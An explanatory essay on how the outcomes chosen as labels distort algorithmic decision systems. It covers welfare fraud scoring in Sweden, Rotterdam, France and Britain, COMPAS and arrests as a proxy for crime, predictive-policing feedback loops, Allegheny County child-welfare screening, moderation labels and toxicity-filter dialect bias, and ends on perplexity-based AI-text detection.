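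The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The welfare agency replied on September 5 that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on November 18 because the processing it had meant to examine had ended, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful.

According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI regulation. It had no plans to bring the model back, since employers now send it data on absences. An employer's record is much more direct evidence of whether a parent was off work on the days claimed, although it doesn't show intent either.

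### Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label

In Rotterdam, reporters had the model but not the outcomes, the reverse of what they had in Sweden. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city gave the newsroom its trained model and source code, and accidentally disclosed the training data without the labels. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year.

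Every training case carried the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" included accidental breaches of the rules. The city described its purpose to the newsroom more as learning quickly about changes in people's living situation or finances than as catching fraud. It wanted nobody to receive too much or too little for long. The label fits that purpose fairly well, since a caseworker can observe an unreported change. The label would also justify a phone call or a letter better than some of the investigations that followed, in which officials reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

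The labels came from an unrepresentative sample. About half the training cases were labelled "yes fraud", compared with about 21 percent of the recipients whom the city investigated at random. The city had mixed its random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations, which could cover, for instance, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. People under 27 were about 7 percent of recipients, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data included 52. Age nevertheless influenced the score more than any other input, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

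The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance and about 20 measures of language. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. To see how a single trait affected the scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, gave everyone in one copy the trait, removed it from everyone in the other, and scored both. It treated the top tenth of scores in the original data as flagged.

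With everything else held fixed, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Women's actual scores averaged only 0.01 above men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when the newsroom changed only sex, so other traits had been hiding part of the effect. Parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but having one child, on its own, raised the chance of a high score by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other traits linked to parenthood, such as a past relationship.

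Small effects added up when the newsroom turned everyone in one copy of the data into a migrant mother and everyone in the other into a single Dutch man. The mothers were more than five times as likely to be flagged. Some of these invented people would be unusual in real life, and without labels nobody could compare the scores with what investigators had found. A higher score might reflect either more breaches or where the city had looked for them.

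The city's internal evaluation rated the model 50 percent better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that means 50 percent more of the checks find a breach, the share would rise from 21 to about 32 percent. The city could then find 210 breaches by checking about 670 people instead of 1,000, sparing about 330 people a pointless investigation. About two thirds of the people it did check would still have broken no rule, even by accident. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the newsroom, called it "essentially random guessing".

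Rotterdam changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, two years after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought risk profiling into public debate. The city acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Removing them would address that problem, but the "yes fraud" label would still include people who had made a mistake.

### Overpayments in France

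France's family benefits fund, CNAF, describes its target more accurately. Its score estimates, from 0 to 1, the probability that CNAF has overpaid a household, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), a court filing led by a digital rights association. CNAF says the model is designed to find files with a high risk of large overpayments, not to target fraud. Overpayments show up in the accounts, so the recorded outcome is much closer to the stated aim than it was in Sweden.

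The model does not, however, look for households that CNAF has underpaid. French officials also do not always distinguish overpayment from fraud. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said the algorithms were meant to target probable errors "or even fraud". CNAF introduced a new version of the model in January 2026 and presented it that April in *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), a press kit on its fight against fraud. The press kit also reported that €508.8 million of fraud was detected in 2025, up from €449.2 million.

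Every month CNAF analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum income or disability benefits all raise a score. CNAF does not use sex or nationality as inputs, but a system can still treat people unequally when its target is accurate and a few inputs are forbidden. Benefits for poor or disabled people often come with more conditions and more frequent declarations, which gives their recipients more chances to make a mistake.

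For example, under one reform, CNAF fills in claimants' income for them. According to minutes of its ethics committee (CNAF, 2025), a household that corrects this figure downward by €150 in each of at least two quarterly declarations is 2.9 times as likely to end up in the model's "target". CNAF found that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, so they make sense as a predictor of overpayment. But the higher risk also applies to households that were right to correct the figure.

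Nicolas Grivel, CNAF's director, defends the checks by arguing that benefits depend on what claimants declare, which exposes the system to errors and fraud (CNAF, 2025, minutes of an earlier meeting). His argument supports having checks, but CNAF could also choose some of the households at random. A working group of the ethics committee expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025, minutes of the group's November meeting). The group was also less confident than the Swedish agency about human involvement, and warned that the law may treat a decision as automated if the score in effect settles it, even though a person takes part.

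Fifteen organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on October 15, 2024. They asked the court to annul the CNAF director's refusal to stop the scoring, according to a later brief by La Quadrature du Net. In December 2025 they gave the court an internal CNAF study from that year, which they say acknowledges the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. The Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman, has also made submissions to the court.

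On January 15, 2026, while the case was under way, CNAF published the source code of its new model. But the claimants are challenging a refusal from 2024, when CNAF was using a version from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that they had to write to CNAF on January 28 to ask for that version's code. The claimants argue that the new version still discriminates.

La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that the court set a deadline of the end of January 2026 for written arguments, and that the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring. The claimants want the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply across the EU.

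### "Incorrect" claims in Britain

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published less about its models. In February 2024 it assessed a machine-learning system that vets Universal Credit payments and helps select people to investigate for possible fraud. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly reported that it showed statistically significant disparities in referrals and in outcomes for every protected characteristic the DWP analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. These disparities are unlikely to be due to chance, but in a system that handles thousands of payments they may be large or trivial.

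In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave none of these figures in her reply of October 22, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). She said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

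The meaning of Greenwood's answer depends largely on the word "directly". The answer is compatible with the 2024 assessment if a member of staff looks at each flagged claim before anyone refers it to the fraud team. It would also be true of a model that chooses claims for some other kind of check. Greenwood then listed the department's measures against fraud, including the Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims "at risk of being incorrect".

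Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The label matters here as much as it did in Sweden. According to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the British advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, a claim at risk of being "incorrect" may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. If the department trains its model on that whole category, a high score could belong to someone who committed fraud, someone who misread a question, or someone the department has been underpaying.

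## Arrests and referrals counted as conduct

A mistake on a benefit form is there whether or not an investigator looks for it. An arrest exists only because police made one, and a report of child neglect exists only because somebody called. When a system predicts outcomes like these, the institution's own activity helps to produce the label. Leaving false arrests aside, for any group of people

arrest rate = offence rate × chance that police arrest an offender.

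Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 adults, of whom 100 use illegal drugs. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 30 of its users, but only 10 in the second. The recorded arrest rates are 3 percent and 1 percent. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents of the first neighbourhood three times as risky on average, although drug use is equally common in both. The model misses the 160 users who were not arrested, and checking the 40 people it flags would not reveal this error, because all of them did use drugs.

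Suppose a person offends with probability p, and police then arrest them with probability q. In the earlier notation, the average label is qp and the error d is −(1 − q)p. Two groups that offend at the same rate get different average labels whenever q differs between them. Many risk scores also use past arrests as an input, so the same difference in policing affects both the input and the label.

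There is some direct evidence that q varies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and as a result arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than White people who did the same. They also cite a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people speed. Their own theorem explains why adding a neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of crime.

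### The COMPAS dispute

In 2014, police in Broward County, Florida, arrested Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old White man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had scored 3 after shoplifting tools worth $86. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft, and Borden had no new charges. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, opens with these two cases.

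Two cases are weak evidence, but the reporters also had scores for thousands of defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, then checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag. The percentages below come from their published counts. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people who had no flag.

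| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this in Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag meant about the same for both groups, as the last row suggests, and that the score ranked people about equally well in both. ProPublica's own figures support the second point too: given two defendants of the same race, the score put them in the right order about 62 percent of the time for either race. Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right. Because the rearrest rates differed,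 no imperfect score could have satisfied both standards. (Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data files, so the rearrest rates are best treated as approximate.)

Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe asked whether rearrest measures reoffending. ProPublica adopted the definition of reoffending in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Its article states that Borden "did not reoffend", but the reporters could know only that nobody had charged her.

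Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much this could matter. They supposed that White and Black defendants had really reoffended at the same rate, and that police had missed the extra White reoffenders. In ProPublica's table, that means about 294 White defendants reoffended without an arrest. Nobody knows what scores those people had, but the formulas put limits on the result. Applied to ProPublica's counts, they give:

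| Scores of the 294 missed White reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flagged people who reoffended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All low | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Flagged as often as known reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All flagged | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, for comparison | 45% | 28% | 63% |

The error rates don't match in any of these rows. In the middle row, the gap in false positive rates is wider than the one ProPublica reported, and Northpointe's defence also fails, because a flagged White defendant would be much more likely to have reoffended than a flagged Black one. Fogliato and colleagues found that most possible ways of distributing the missed reoffenders make the disparities larger. This weakens a common view of the dispute, that the unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal reoffending.

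The exercise assumes that there were no false arrests and that police caught every Black reoffender. The authors made both assumptions for simplicity and admit they are implausible. The exercise also assumes equal reoffending, which is more plausible for some kinds of crime than for others.

### How closely arrests track crime

Surveys cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Researchers have generally trusted arrests for violence more as a measure of offending, because police have less discretion over whether to make them and because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

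In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested how well arrests reflect violent offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016. Police in 16 states had reported the incidents to an FBI database that records the offender's apparent race even when nobody is arrested. The researchers kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that led to an arrest.

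| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, the reverse of the gap for drugs. Most of the difference comes from where the incidents occurred. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure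 for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

The researchers offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents with long experience of over-policing may be less willing to help officers, but the data can't distinguish between the two. A regression that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime didn't settle the role of race either, since the estimated effect was small for assaults and changed direction depending on which incidents the researchers included.

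Arrest tracks offending most closely for murder, which has high arrest rates and a fairly small gap. The gap is even smaller for rape, but police arrest only about a quarter of the rape offenders they know about. A tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime will therefore underrate people likely to commit rape compared with people equally likely to commit assault. It will also underrate people in Memphis compared with people in Nashville.

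These rates cover only crimes that police recorded. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to survey estimates Fogliato and colleagues cite, and some police agencies may leave out incidents that led to no arrest. The table is still enough to rule out a single correction for race. Raising the estimated risk of White defendants might make a score more accurate for drug crime but less accurate for assault.

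### Defendants with no outcome

Selective labels can hide a real difference between groups, because police can rearrest only the people whom judges release. Suppose judges release 70 of the 100 defendants in one group, and police rearrest 21 of them. In another group of 100, judges release 90 and police rearrest 27. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 30 percent in both groups. If judges had released everyone, the rate in the first group could have been between 21 and 51 percent, depending on how many of the 30 detained people police would have rearrested. The rate in the second group could have been between 27 and 37 percent, so the records do not show which group would have had the higher rate.

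The true rates are above 30 percent if judges detained the people most likely to offend, but may be close to 30 percent if they mostly detained people who could not pay bail. Training a model on released defendants builds in the second assumption by default.

These selective labels also complicate any test of a new tool because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the decisions the tool is supposed to improve. Statisticians are developing methods for this situation and have tried one set in criminal justice. Over 60 percent of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools before trial, according to a 2019 count that Liu and colleagues cite. They argue that the tools should be compared with judges deciding alone, who may be more or less biased. New Jersey detained far fewer people before trial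 after it adopted an algorithmic assessment, but they caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

### How patrols can feed on their own records

Place-based predictive policing raises a further problem, because where officers go today affects what they record, and the records decide where they go tomorrow. PredPol, once among the largest American vendors, borrowed its model from earthquake research, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It estimates the rate of crime in area r at time t as

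λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ_r is the area's baseline rate and the sum covers every past incident there, at times t_i. Each incident raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no input for race.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac described the algorithm as "predicting future policing, not future crime". It would have sent police to Black residents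 at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

That first run only reproduced the bias already in the records. To create a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent officers, then fed the new records back into it. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and others then grew steadily.

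One objection to Lum and Isaac's study is that PredPol did not make predictions about drug crime, and another is that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answered both in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. She said that they chose drugs because a health survey offered an independent measure of drug use, and that the loop doesn't depend on where users live. Her second answer is sound, but the loop does depend on the extra 20 percent, which the researchers chose rather than observed.

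Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why a loop can run away. They imagine a single officer, two areas, and an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the matching area.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

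If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the number of balls of each colour at the start. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls ends up 60 percent red on average. The officer finds more crime in A because they go there more often, so new records never correct the old imbalance.

Now let a visit to A uncover a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. A sensible split would send the officer to B on about 52 percent of days. But if s is B's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

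0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)),

which is larger than s unless s is 0 or 1. At s = 50 percent it is 52.4 percent, and at s = 90 percent it is 90.8 percent. B's share has nowhere to settle except 100 percent, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it gets there with probability 1.

The proof applies to an endless run, which matters more than discussions of the model usually acknowledge. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour would need over 30 billion recorded crimes before B's share reached 90 percent. Convergence is quicker when the areas differ more. In a simulation with Oakland's figures, the busier of two areas had 57 percent of the estimated drug use, but it also had a head start in police records, and old records gradually dropped out. Within 1,000 simulated days, that area was receiving every patrol.

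Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they also come from areas without an officer. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols. That is above the correct share of 57 percent, but far below the 100 percent the area would get without residents' reports.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues prove is simple. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in A, the department throws away 90 percent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 percent of those they discover in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. New red and black balls then arrive in proportion to

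(share of A × λ_A × share of B) and (share of B × λ_B × share of A).

The shares cancel and leave the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B. The same filter brought PredPol's simulated predictions close to the correct split, though they remained noisy. The filter corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for how they behave there. If officers search more people per visit in A than in B, the department will learn the wrong ratio. The authors acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries do not follow true crime rates.

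### Evidence from real patrols

The best field evidence on bias conflicts with the simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 by 500 feet. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, had picked the boxes, and the officers were not told which.

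The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analyst's, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions but fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third, Foothill.

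The algorithm in this trial used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, most of which come from victims. The result therefore doesn't contradict Lum and Isaac, who used records of drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for systems built on arrests. The trial compared the algorithm with an analyst who also looked for hotspots, so a bias common to both would not show up. The two methods alternated in the same divisions, so a slow feedback loop would have affected the records behind both. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, notes that the company's founders carried out the research.

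*Negotiating Risk Boundaries*, a British study of AI in policing, summarises The Markup's analysis of real PredPol predictions, which were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly White. This finding shows who would have been subject to the extra patrols, but it does not establish a feedback loop, since recorded crime may have differed that much before the software arrived.

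Relying on victims' reports does not remove the bias, because people report crime at different rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation for Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had. The paper's own simulation covers Baltimore, where police have used predictive tools since about 2018. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers where past crime was concentrated. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking could reverse over a longer period. In some runs the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias has to be checked in each city.

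*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists hotspot mapping among current police uses of AI and gives West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as a British example. The European Union restricts some predictions about whether an individual will offend, but those limits do not generally cover forecasts about places.

### Calls about children in Allegheny County

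In child welfare, members of the public detect much of the suspected abuse and neglect. When a teacher or relative in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports a suspicion to a hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how the screener sees a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when making this decision, before any caseworker visits.

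The intended target is harm to the child. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives one proxy, re-referral (another call about the same child), as an example of how the county's data measure future harm. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the score estimates another proxy, placement in foster care within two years.

Re-referral depends on who is watching the family and how readily they call. Unlike the drug arrests in the opening example, it can also overstate what happened, because a neighbour may call about a family that has done nothing wrong. Reporting laws affect it too. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania required more kinds of people to report suspected abuse, and *AI Mismatches* points out that this made the training data inconsistent. The county's dataset of about 80,000 calls runs from September 2008 to April 2016, so a family with the same problems was more likely to be reported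 near the end of that period than at the start.

Placement in foster care is stronger evidence of serious harm than a phone call, since it requires officials to act. But it is also the agency's own decision. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and most placements result from an investigation. A high score can therefore help bring about the placement it predicts, and harm to a child whose case nobody investigates may never enter the data.

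The inputs include criminal histories and records from child protection, mental health, and drug and alcohol services. These records can also make two equally troubled families look different because one of them relied on public help. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a county programme leaves a record there, while one who pays a private clinic may not.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research which found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Without a record of actual maltreatment, though, we can't tell how much of a racial gap in recommended investigations is error. Other research it describes found that screeners received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. This was partly because the tool and the screeners assessed different things.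 *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) explains that screeners judged a family's present circumstances, while the tool predicted an outcome from administrative data. The two judgements can differ because a child in immediate danger may still be unlikely to enter foster care within two years.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that screeners have access to hundreds of pieces of administrative data about a family and struggle to use them systematically. The county introduced the score to condense these data, particularly for calls that give too little information to judge the risk. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of summary, but it does not show that predicted placement is the right one. The choice of target matters because county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when a score is among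 the highest.

The same county uses another model, Hello Baby, to find families with newborns who might benefit from support. According to *AI Mismatches*, a moderately accurate model is acceptable for this use. A family that Hello Baby wrongly selects gets an offer of help, rather than the investigation that may follow a wrong selection by the screening tool.

Interest in such tools has spread beyond Allegheny. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. These tools may affect families less than supporters or critics expect, since *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match a score.

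## Deciding whether a rule was broken: human labels, toxicity filters and language models

Police forces and benefits agencies produce labels in their ordinary work. A forum that wants to remove abusive comments may have no past decisions to learn from, so it pays people to label examples. It can ask them about the facts a rule mentions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and have a program apply the rule to these factual labels. Or it can show people the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it, which produces judgement labels. If judging only meant establishing facts and applying a rule to them, both methods would give the same result.

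### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the results differ. They invented four codes with three features each, and an item broke a code if it had any of that code's features.

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations with factual labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
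| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled every item in each condition. In the factual condition, workers never saw the rule. They answered yes or no for each feature, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to at least one. In the judgement condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

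Part of the gap could arise because workers in the factual condition had three chances to report a violation. A worker who wrongly says yes to each feature 5 percent of the time will report a violation in about 14 percent of harmless items (1 − 0.95³). But workers in the factual condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which the extra chances can't explain.

The factual labels and the judgements might also differ because people who read the rule know more about the situation. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may show very little for a party. To test this, the researchers ran a third condition that asked the factual questions but added context, for instance that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The labels still differed significantly from the judgements. For meals and dogs, adding context did not significantly change the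 factual labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people attach different costs to the two kinds of answer. A wrong answer about a fact misdescribes the world, but a wrong finding of violation may harm somebody. Decision theory makes the idea precise. A worker who thinks a feature is present with probability p, and wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low, should say yes when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

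where c_FP is the cost of a wrong yes and c_FN the cost of a wrong no. If the costs are equal, the worker says yes above one half. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the bar rises to three quarters, and every item in between gets a yes as a fact and a no as a judgement.

This explanation fits where the differences appeared. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 38 percent of the meal photographs, but for 63 percent of those on which the factual labellers had disagreed with one another. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure how workers weighed their mistakes.

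The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's judgements. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching from factual to judgement labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from switching to a larger language model, although results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

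These numbers may not carry over to real systems. The codes were invented, the workers all lived in the United States or Canada, and nobody lost a job or an apartment because of their answers. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than among ordinary comments or photographs. The gap was smallest for comments, the setting closest to an existing use, and only 3.5 percent of them got significantly different labels.

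The study also treats people's judgements as the right answer, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgement. But a strict school governor might argue that the lenient workers had failed to apply the code. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct.

The study provides good evidence that factual labels make a system harsher, but little evidence about discrimination. Factual labels raised the predicted rate of violations by 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women, a very small difference. Whether the extra harshness affects some groups more than others depends on whose clothes, meals or comments tend to be borderline.

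Real rules also often leave out what moderators actually do. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which comments moderators had removed from 97 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. A small model trained on each community's own removals scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false removals and has a maximum of 1. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given its official rules. The rules did help in some communities. In the fantasy football community, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model scored 0.82.

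Kim and colleagues conclude that the criteria moderators apply in practice often can't be inferred from the written ones. A model trained on moderators' removals learns those criteria, along with any prejudices the moderators had.

### Toxicity filters and dialect

A rule against abuse concerns what one person does to another, but a filter usually receives only the words. Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, as an example of a system that applies factual labels to rule-breaking. The service has been widely used for years but will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

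The best-known evidence that such filters penalise a dialect came in 2019, when Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English.

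The labels are one source of the problem. Research from 2022 that the review describes found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring more annotators doesn't necessarily help. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

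Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error that comes from the difficulty of the item, ρ_i is the annotator's own lasting tendency, and σ_ijt covers passing lapses such as tiredness. Averaging over many annotators shrinks the last term towards zero. It leaves β_j untouched, and it replaces ρ_i with the average tendency of the people hired. If most of them misread a dialect, a hundred labels per tweet will be about as wrong as ten. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks, hate speech among them, in which the true label differs from one annotator to the next, so that there is no single μ_j to recover.

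Even if the annotators are not prejudiced, a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse because the name appears mostly in abusive training examples. Kim and colleagues' Reddit models show something similar. Given only the phrase "Asian man", they predicted removal with an average probability of 0.68, slightly more than for "fucked up" (0.65). Moderators had removed half of the training comments, so an uninformative phrase would have scored about 0.5.

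Friends may greet each other with a word that would be a slur from a stranger, but a filter that processes one post at a time has no information about who is talking to whom. The review describes a test by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. The scorer rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

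Newer tests suggest that the dialect problem persists in older models still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. These ratios may overstate the practical effect. For example, an average score 1.8 times as high could mean a rise from 0.02 to 0.036, and a site that removes posts scoring above 0.5 might then remove hardly any more of them. Ghimire also argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold, which people choose and which looks neutral.

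### Predictable prose as evidence of cheating

Universities make a similar substitution when they look for AI-written work. They want to know whether a student did the work, but a detector has only the finished text. Many detectors measure how predictable the text is, often by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each of the N words. If the model gave every word a one in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to write predictable text, so these detectors take a low value as a sign of AI. People who write in a second language, with a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, also tend to write predictable text.

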